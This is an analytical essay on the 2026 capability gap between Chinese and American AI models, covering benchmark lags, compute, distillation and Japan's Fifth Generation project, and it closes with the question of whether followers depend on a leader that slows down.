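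Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the mid-sized model that led Epoch AI's index in June 2024, scored higher than the larger Claude 3 Opus. Lambert attributes much of this to Anthropic's having distilled versions of Opus into Sonnet. He cites it as a reason Chinese models could pass American ones, though he considers that unlikely. Anthropic had unrestricted use of Opus and the data and compute of a leading laboratory, so the example probably overstates what a company could achieve by training on a rival's text.

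Kimi K3 is the closest thing to a test of the claim between rivals. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, it generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Most of the American models whose outputs the agencies said Moonshot trained on are older than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the agencies are right about the training and Moonshot's benchmarks are accurate, K3 has outperformed nearly all of those models. In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to Fable 5 for programming front ends, the parts of websites that users see (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). Moonshot admitted that K3 still had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model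 haunting Silicon Valley*.

A student model can surpass its teacher more easily than it can overtake the leader, because the leader has usually released a better model by the time the student is ready. In Gan's model, distillation raises the catch-up rate δ. If it doubled the rate for a follower that does no research of its own, the gap would shrink from 8 points to 4 and the lag from seven months to three and a half, but the follower would still never catch up. A leader can also keep its best model private for a while, in which case even a perfect student would only match the leader's previous release. To get ahead, the follower has to do its own research, which requires compute.

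## The gap between American and Chinese models, and the part played by compute

No Chinese model has yet reached the frontier. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023, and American companies also set the records of 2026. The best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

If copying keeps a follower behind, we would expect a lag like this. But Chinese developers also have far fewer chips than their American rivals, and even a company with many original ideas would fall behind if it lacked the chips to test them. The measurements fit both explanations, and in the autumn of 2026 they gave conflicting results on whether the gap was closing.

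### The lag in months

To calculate a lag, an evaluator needs a single score for each model's general ability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets one by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of ability a solves a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

and chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch AI's index uses a similar calculation.

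In May 2026 CAISI (2026) converted these abilities to points and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93 percent of the time.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered what was probably the best open-weight model at the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both Chinese models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, the blogger scaling01 calculated its lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). One was Epoch AI's, using a preliminary score. The other was from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that averages benchmarks using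 weights it chooses.

| Chinese model | Measured by | American models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, cybersecurity only | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cybersecurity only | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
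| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis's index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 months |

The lag probably shortened in the first half of 2026. UK AISI had estimated from its tests that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January.

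Epoch AI also gave that gap as 8 points, which would take the leader seven months to cover at the usual 14 points a year. The two figures are consistent because the best score had been rising unusually fast, from about 150 in mid-November 2025 to 159 in late April, or 9 points in a little over five months.

### Autumn 2026: 3 percent or 18 points

In October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the American lead over China had fallen to 3 percent, the lowest ever, according to Guancha's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). The lead had been 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May. The analysts measured it with a test called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4.

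Two months later, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model had been only 4 points behind.

Some of the increase from 4 points to 18 comes from a change in the index. Its latest version gives 60 percent of the weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent to complex agentic tasks, and Chinese models do worse on both. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. This increase looks real, and it followed a burst of American releases.

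### Why the measures disagree

On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored between two American models released a month apart, so its estimated lag depends on which one it is matched with. Fitting a trend line through many releases gives a steadier estimate, and scaling01 used this method to put the lag at 6.1 months on Epoch AI's index and 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's. The trends imply that Chinese models will never catch up on the first index but will pass American models in late 2027 on the second. The December figures are already far from the second forecast.

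Developers also choose which results to publish. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as models two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance, found it eight months behind. The difference came mainly from tests DeepSeek had not reported, two of which used non-public questions.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
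| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

The public tests in this table are much easier, and models that all score above 90 percent have little room to differ. DeepSeek may also have tuned its model to well-known tests. The scores can't show how much each cause contributed.

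Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 model on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent tasks and none covered advanced mathematics, where Epoch AI found K3 behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The researcher Florian Brand complained in July that each side in these arguments picks its favorite benchmarks (Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*).

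Opinions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 varied. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, as reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and guessed six. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cybersecurity.

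The gap between American and Chinese models is smallest when it is measured by people's votes. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent on a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The best models on such leaderboards score around 1,500, so the lead is about 40 points, and voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without changing anyone's preferences. Many of the questions users ask are also easy enough for both models to answer well, which can narrow the gap.

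All of these comparisons leave out models that a company has finished but not released. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, but Chinese developers often released models within a week of finishing training, according to Lambert. Comparing release dates can therefore understate the lag by a month or more. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

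Chinese models seem to have lagged American ones in general ability by four to eight months up to the summer of 2026. The lag was probably longer by December.

### The case that compute explains the lag

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a developer probably could not make up for a disadvantage of that size.

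A developer with less compute could discover better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs, but these would close the gap only if they helped it more than they helped the leader. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to be efficient and to try risky ideas that a company with huge training runs might avoid. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Richer companies can run more of them, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger models. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

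Leaders and followers copy each other, but copying takes time. Even if a follower understood the leader's new method on the day of release, it would still have to train a model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing research. Distillation helps the follower most, but Epoch AI thought it saved too little compute to make up for the tenfold difference.

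The largest data centers show how far apart the two countries are in compute. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which estimates Horinger's capacity from satellite images and public documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts that capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 for early 2028, which would still be only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

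China has plenty of electricity for such sites but not enough chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each is slower. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if America exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

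Chinese developers have partly avoided the restrictions by using American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all such access. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a forecast that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

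Some Chinese developers were pessimistic even before the new rule. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that "the gap is actually widening", and eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described similar caution among others in January. In his 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng blamed imitation for China's position, but he also said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. According to secondhand accounts, in 2026 he attributed all the differences to compute. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that has learned to do original work may still lack chips. But a developer also has an obvious reason to blame its chips rather than its researchers.

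### What compute does not explain

According to Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released 16 days later, took roughly a hundredth as many, about 4.8 × 10²⁴, and scored only about two points lower. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Alibaba may have saved compute by learning from other companies' models. Still, a company can evidently have many chips and use them badly. Meta, too, has had far more compute than any Chinese start-up but has never led.

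The trend in early 2026 also fit the compute explanation poorly. Lambert had expected Chinese models to fall further behind as training grew more expensive, but said in July that the opposite seemed to be happening. He suspected that Chinese laboratories get more out of each dollar, though he was unsure why. Salaries are lower, and a Moonshot engineer told him that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. Brand added that the laboratories have small teams, made up mostly of people in their twenties, that concentrate on a single model. The laboratories also serve far fewer users than OpenAI, so they can use a larger share of their chips for research.

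But both men thought Chinese laboratories had gained a lot of compute through smuggling, foreign data centers and domestic chips. If they are right, the shorter lag of early 2026 supports the compute explanation after all, though nobody outside the laboratories knows how many chips they have.

A lack of originality is not an obvious explanation for the gap either. Other developers have adopted DeepSeek's attention method and its reinforcement learning algorithm, and Morningstar reports that researchers praised Kimi K3 for algorithmic innovations, including a form of attention that processes long texts with less memory. Chinese companies have not yet originated anything as important as the Transformer or reasoning models, but Google and OpenAI, which developed those, had more compute than almost anyone else. An approach like reasoning may show its value only after many large experiments, in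 which case a shortage of chips also makes breakthroughs less likely.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A steady lag between Chinese and American models is poor evidence that either compute or imitation is the cause. Epoch AI guessed that the lag had not changed much over the years because China's disadvantage in compute had not changed much. Someone who blames imitation could say that Chinese labs' habit of imitating had not changed much either. Separating the two explanations requires a period in which one of these changes while the other stays the same.

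Even then the effect may be hard to see. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute does research at about a third of the leader's speed. Suppose the follower is seven months behind and then doubles its compute. If compute is the problem, its lag should fall to about 5.7 months. If it does no useful research regardless of compute, the lag should stay at seven. The difference of 1.3 months is smaller than the disagreement between Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's indexes about Kimi K3.

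A larger change in compute would be more informative. DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. That would be about six times the power of the AI computers now at Horinger. If DeepSeek gets the cluster working and still trails by the same amount two years later, the compute explanation will be hard to defend.

The November rule is a test in the other direction, but its effect will be hard to isolate because American companies are cutting off distillation at the same time. If Chinese models fall back in 2027, the cause could be fewer chips or fewer answers from Claude to train on. The rule can't explain why the gap widened in late 2026, because it took effect only 19 days before Huxiu's figures, and developers had trained those models before then.

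The leaders' own AI may also widen the gap. According to Huxiu's article, Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 percent. A company with better models and more chips to run them can speed up its research further, so Chinese developers could fall behind even if their share of the world's compute and their originality stayed the same.

### Success without the lead

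Followers have done best in open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead in capability. Z.ai and then Moonshot released the most capable open-weight models of mid-2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three champions with dozens of Chinese developers that take turns in the lead. Between April and December, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax each had the strongest Chinese model at some point.

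Low prices helped Chinese models spread, but that advantage has become less secure. In May, CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index at an average of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens to finish a task.

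Chinese models' share of use is hard to measure. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, are Chinese. Epoch AI warns that this ranking is misleading, because most people who use Claude do not go through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's figures also exclude anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, which open weights make easy.

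Wide use of Chinese models has brought in little money. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 but was only $105 million in 2025. Investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, about 600 times that revenue. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, thought the Chinese industry might not make a profit until 2030. More than 1,100 language models compete in China, and he doubted that any company could build a lasting advantage while all of them sold much the same service at low margins.

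Video generation is the clearest case of Chinese companies leading outright. OpenAI's Sora made AI video famous in February 2024, but Chinese models have since ranked first in comparisons of video generators, and Huxiu's article says they still lead. They lead in capability, though in a narrower field than general-purpose language models. Their lead counts against the idea that Chinese developers can only follow. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the chip shortage, which may matter less for video than for the largest language models.

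Commercial success is the weakest part of these followers' record, so it would be wrong to call their achievement "only commercialization". They have had more success in influencing what other people build with, because a company that adapts Kimi or Qwen depends on choices that Moonshot or Alibaba made. This influence is closer to what Fang and Zhang mean by technological leadership, which depends on whose standards others accept. In July 2026, Xi Jinping committed China to openness in AI as a strategy. But a developer can replace one free model with another, and American companies have started releasing their own, so this kind of lead may be no easier to keep than a place at the frontier.

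## Choosing a different approach: Japan's Fifth Generation project and today's critics of language models

In 1982 the Japanese government set out to lead the world in AI with a kind of computer that nobody else was building. The Fifth Generation project ran for eleven years and reached its main technical targets, but computer makers had little use for the results. Some scientists in China and the West now want to leave language models for another approach, betting that language models will hit a limit and that the other approach will get past it first.

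### A deliberate break with copying

By the end of the 1970s Japanese computers were about as advanced as foreign ones, and companies such as Fujitsu sold machines that ran IBM's software. Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the Fifth Generation project, recalled in Kahaner's (1993) report *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* that officials were discussing whether national projects should stop chasing foreign technology and attempt riskier, original work. National pride also played a part. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) had written ten years earlier that the project would refute the charge that Japan only exploited imported knowledge. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983), in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, called it an attempt to "break out of the habit of copying".

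After more than a hundred meetings, a committee set up for the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) chose to build the new computers around logic programming. A logic programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can conclude that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Each application of a rule is called a logical inference. The committee expected computers of the 1990s to hold large stores of human knowledge in this form. It wanted a machine with a thousand processors that worked in parallel and made between 100 million and a billion inferences a second.

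Logic programming came from Europe, where Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had invented it, and McCarthy reported that some Japanese scientists thought the project still looked too much to the West. Japan was leaving IBM's approach for one that others had developed but no large computer maker had adopted, much as Korean firms later did with the CDMA standard for mobile phones.

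### What the project built

MITI paid for the whole project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. Japanese computer companies lent young researchers to a new institute, ICOT, usually for about three years. ICOT began with about 40 researchers. By fiscal 1991 it had 90, and another 500 people were working on the project at the companies, according to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994).

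The researchers started with Prolog, the main logic programming language. Prolog tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first fails, which makes the work hard to divide among many processors. Kazunori Ueda therefore designed a language in which each rule begins with a condition. The computer commits to a rule whose condition holds and discards the alternatives, so it never goes back. The language gave up Prolog's automatic search through every possibility, but it let many processors work at once. ICOT based its language, KL1, on Ueda's design.

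By 1992 ICOT had a set of parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total and an operating system written in KL1. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist whose book McCarthy had reviewed, put their speed at 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. ICOT's researchers wrote programs that reasoned about legal cases, compared protein sequences and proved theorems. The theorem prover later settled some open problems about quasigroups, a kind of algebraic structure.

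### The verdicts of 1992

The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close" and that the government would give the software to anyone who wanted it. In that story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that people had once criticized the project as reckless and now criticized it for not achieving its grand goals. A MITI committee praised the research but thought it too far from the market's needs for companies to sell anything based on it within a few years. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Wolfgang Bibel (1992) judged the project an outstanding success but put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero".

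Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States had worked with ICOT. Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, listed the questions he thought it had answered, including these:

| Question | Stevens's answer |
|---|---|
| Can logic programming support a whole, useful computing system? | Yes |
| Is such a system so much easier to use that people will switch to it at once? | No |
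| Does special hardware run knowledge-based programs faster than ordinary hardware? | No |
| Will the world adopt knowledge-based systems as a major alternative to its usual programming methods? | Probably not |
| Did the project make Japan more visible in computer science? | Absolutely |

### Why ordinary computers won

ICOT's processors had special instructions for running KL1. *What is PIM?*, a description of the machines, gives the speed of one processor as 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second on a simple test. In November 1993 the researchers released a version of KL1 for ordinary workstations. It ran at 2 million inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from DEC. So a processor that anyone could buy was roughly three to twelve times as fast at running KL1 as one designed for it. (The ratio is only a rough guide, because the tests and units may differ.)

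Bibel had pointed out that a special machine takes years to design, and that general-purpose machines may improve enough in that time to make up for not being specialized. Furukawa reported that the project's own processors had quadrupled in speed every three years. If ordinary processors improve at that rate, a special design that is four times as fast loses its advantage by arriving three years late. Bibel expected dedicated machines to win in the end. They have for neural networks, because so many customers now pay for each new design, but logic programming never had a market of that size.

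The project also failed to find the customers it needed. ICOT's applications remained demonstrations, and Feigenbaum thought computer makers became disenchanted because the applications weren't in real use and the programming language was outside the mainstream. Shapiro thought the applications showed that logic programming was practical but not that it was better, because they hadn't been developed by people who needed them. McCarthy had found a deeper problem in 1983, when he asked who at ICOT was working on giving computers common sense and learned that no one was. AI researchers later had much more success with programs that learn from data than with hand-written rules. The project was right that AI would need many processors working in parallel, but they turned out to be needed for multiplying matrices rather than for the logical inference ICOT had planned.

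The plan made it hard to change course. David Warren, a British logic programming researcher, wrote in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases, milestones and machines to deliver. ICOT did replace Prolog when it proved unsuitable, but every part of the project still depended on logic programming.

### The defenders' reply

Nakamura and Shibuya replied in *Japan's technology policy* (1996) that the goal had never been to make Japanese industry more competitive. They said the government was funding basic research that the whole world could use, and that the project produced it. The historian Colin Garvey likewise points out that the project had no plans for commercial products, but that American experts still portrayed it as an economic threat.

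The project trained hundreds of young researchers, who worked at ICOT or with it. About 30 moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and foreign scientists began to treat Japanese colleagues as equals. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri, 1997) describes the spread of knowledge as the project's most important result but expresses doubt that it was a model for other projects.

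Furukawa's account of the early discussions supports the claim about the goals. But the companies that lent their staff evidently hoped for something they could sell, and training researchers is not the same as leading. Meanwhile, Japanese companies did well with expert systems, an AI technique that American laboratories had pioneered. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists. The house builder Sekisui Heim estimated that its $3.5 million investment in them was saving it $8 million a year. A panel chaired by Feigenbaum found that Japan had matched the United States in using expert systems, relative to the size of its economy, while the Americans still led in basic research, according to Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S*. The project may have helped by training engineers, but Japan's commercial success with expert systems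 came from following the American approach.

### Zhu Songchun's alternative

Zhu Songchun is the best-known Chinese scientist to argue that his country should stop following the American approach to AI. He returned to Beijing in 2020 after a long career in the United States and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In an interview reported in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he said that the United States had persuaded the world that general AI depends on data, compute and chips, which others cannot match. As a result, he argued, companies elsewhere lose confidence, capital flows to America, and the gap widens. Zhu saw the hundred-models rush of 2023 as wasteful imitation. He wants China to set its own problems and follow the principle "you do you, and I'll do me".

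Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also complained about imitation, but he wanted Chinese companies to improve the Transformer. Zhu thinks that larger language models cannot lead to general intelligence. He compares China's achievements with these models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

A language model learns one simple task, predicting the next word, from trillions of words. Zhu calls for the reverse, "small data, big tasks", in which a system learns from few examples and can handle many tasks. In his view, a general AI must be able to do an unlimited variety of tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance. It must also notice for itself what needs doing and base its decisions on values instead of patterns in data. BIGAI's Tong Test, modeled on developmental tests for infants, measures vision, language, cognition, movement and learning. It also measures a system's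 values, from simple self-interest up to the interests of a group.

In January 2024, BIGAI presented Tongtong, a virtual child in a simulated home. In demonstrations, the program straightened a crooked picture and wiped up spilled milk without being told to. BIGAI itself compared the program's abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old, and a 2025 version's to those of a five- or six-year-old. Because BIGAI also designed the Tong Test, a good score on it would not show that Tongtong can do anything useful that a language model can't.

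### The CSET study

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argued that Zhu was far from alone. It collected statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubted that language models alone would produce general AI. Much like Western critics, they complained that the models make things up, reason poorly, use too much data and energy, and have no experience of the physical world.

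The scientists differed over what to do about it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wants to mirror the structure of the human brain and is building a system from spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine language models with brain-inspired systems and with robots that learn from their surroundings. Tang Jie argued that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", but he also thought scaling had a long way to go, and he founded Zhipu. So at least some of these critics want to add to language models rather than abandon them.

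To find out whether research matched the statements, Hannas and colleagues searched for Chinese papers since 2021 that discussed both general AI and language models. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic, and listed 24 as examples of work on the models' shortcomings. The list is weak evidence that Chinese researchers are looking for alternatives. About half of the 24 papers have language models or ChatGPT in their titles, and several of those are about improving such models, for example by fine-tuning them more efficiently. Only a few, including three on spiking networks, propose a different kind of system. Hannas and colleagues also did not run the same search for American papers, so their results can't show that Chinese research is more varied.

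Its evidence from government policy is better but points to a modest commitment. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published a plan for general AI. Four of the five items in the relevant section dealt with language models, and the fifth called for "exploring new paths", including brain-inspired systems and robots. In 2024 Beijing's Haidian District, home to more than 1,300 AI companies, added a three-year plan for embodied AI. The state may also have a political motive. Hannas and colleagues suggest that an AI with built-in values would ease its leaders' fear of losing control over models' output.

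The study recommended that the American government support several approaches to general AI, to end what it called a "monoculture", and that it monitor Chinese research more closely through open sources. It warned that China might repeat its success with solar panels. But Chinese companies came to dominate solar power by producing an American invention more cheaply and on a much larger scale, so the comparison better fits countries that follow the leader's approach than countries that choose a different one.

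### LeCun's alternative

Western critics have made similar arguments. François Chollet, then at Google, said that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Yann LeCun, who had long argued that such models would not reach human intelligence, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026, more than twice what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation.

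LeCun wants to build world models, which learn how the world behaves, largely from video, and can then predict the results of an action. Predicting every pixel of the next scene would waste effort on details nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. His proposed design instead predicts a summary. An encoder E turns the present scene x and the later scene y into lists of numbers, and a predictor P tries to get from one list to the other. Training reduces the error

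‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖².

If the encoder learns to leave out unpredictable details, the system can concentrate on what matters, such as where a falling cup will land. But the encoder could also reduce the error to zero by producing the same numbers for every scene, in which case it would have learned nothing. Much of the research on such systems aims to prevent this.

### Have language models reached a ceiling?

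The critics' case depends on the common approach ceasing to improve before it reaches the goal. One of LeCun's arguments was that small errors accumulate as a model writes, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong somewhere. Much of this objection no longer applies to reasoning models such as R1-Zero, because they learn to correct their mistakes.

When CSET published its study, reasoning models were four months old. Zhu thought language models lacked mathematical reasoning, and Hannas and colleagues wrote that the models' vast memory for text had masked how badly they reasoned. Memory cannot explain two mathematical results from 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took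 up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Models also improved quickly on a test meant to expose their limits. Chollet created the ARC series of puzzles to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

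The critics have a stronger case about the physical world. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, and visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. But language models are making progress here too. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling a simulated humanoid robot. There may be a limit to what language models can do, but the critics of 2024 and 2025 set it too low.

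### Would another approach get there sooner?

Even if language models have a ceiling, the critics are right only if an alternative overtakes them before they reach the goal or their developers find a way around the problem. So far no alternative has come close to what language models achieved in 2026. BIGAI has built a virtual child, and AMI Labs raised its money less than a year ago. A young approach should not have to match a mature one immediately, but the claim that it eventually will has little support so far.

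The alternatives also have to overtake a frontier that keeps advancing, which ICOT's processors failed to do. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will be 28 points higher in two years. A new approach that took two years to develop and scored 20 points above today's best language models would then be 8 points behind. Its developers could also borrow fewer discoveries from others.

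Language models can also help to find their own successor, since they already do part of the leading laboratories' research. Even if the common approach has a limit, it could still be the fastest route to whatever replaces it.

### The case for a portfolio

None of this defeats the best argument for alternatives, which is that someone should pursue them even if each will probably fail. If five approaches each had a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

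1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

Real approaches may fail for shared reasons, which lowers the figure, but a one-in-five chance at the next frontier would still be valuable.

This insurance may delay a developer only slightly. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a developer that moves a tenth of its compute to something new slows its main research by only about 5 percent, while the new work goes at almost a third of the speed it would reach with all the compute. In the earlier example of a follower that did half as much useful research as the leader, the lag would grow from 3.5 months to about 3.7, an increase of less than a week. But this calculation overstates the value of small bets. Nobody could have learned what GPT-3 would do from a model a hundredth of its size, and an approach that works only on a large scale might look like a failure throughout a small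 trial.

The Fifth Generation project was a reasonable bet for Japan as a whole. McCarthy called it a tiny part of the country's computer effort, and Japanese companies led the world in memory chips while ICOT was at work. But the project itself relied on a single approach. Bibel praised it for "betting exclusively on logic", and when logic programming failed to catch on, almost all of the project's technology lost its value at once. McCarthy had recommended that American researchers propose their own goals and compete for money, because a single plan would tend to favor the group with the best political skills. He noted that in 1960 the government had declined to support the approach behind modern integrated circuits.

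A company has less reason than a government to pay for such work, because rivals would soon copy a success, as they did with reasoning models. If Zhu or LeCun made a breakthrough, OpenAI and Google would have far more compute to exploit it. But a small research program in each serious alternative would be useful even to a company that expected somebody else to make the discovery, because it would help the company copy the result sooner. DeepSeek could follow OpenAI in ten weeks because it had already been doing reinforcement learning. A laboratory that had never worked on world models would take longer to copy a good one.

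## What happens to followers when the leader slows down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

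Whether slowing down alone is worthwhile for a leader depends on its followers. If they rely on it for direction, a pause slows everyone and gives researchers more time to make AI safe. If they can advance without it, the leader gives up its lead and gains little time, because a rival soon builds dangerous systems anyway.

### China as a fast follower

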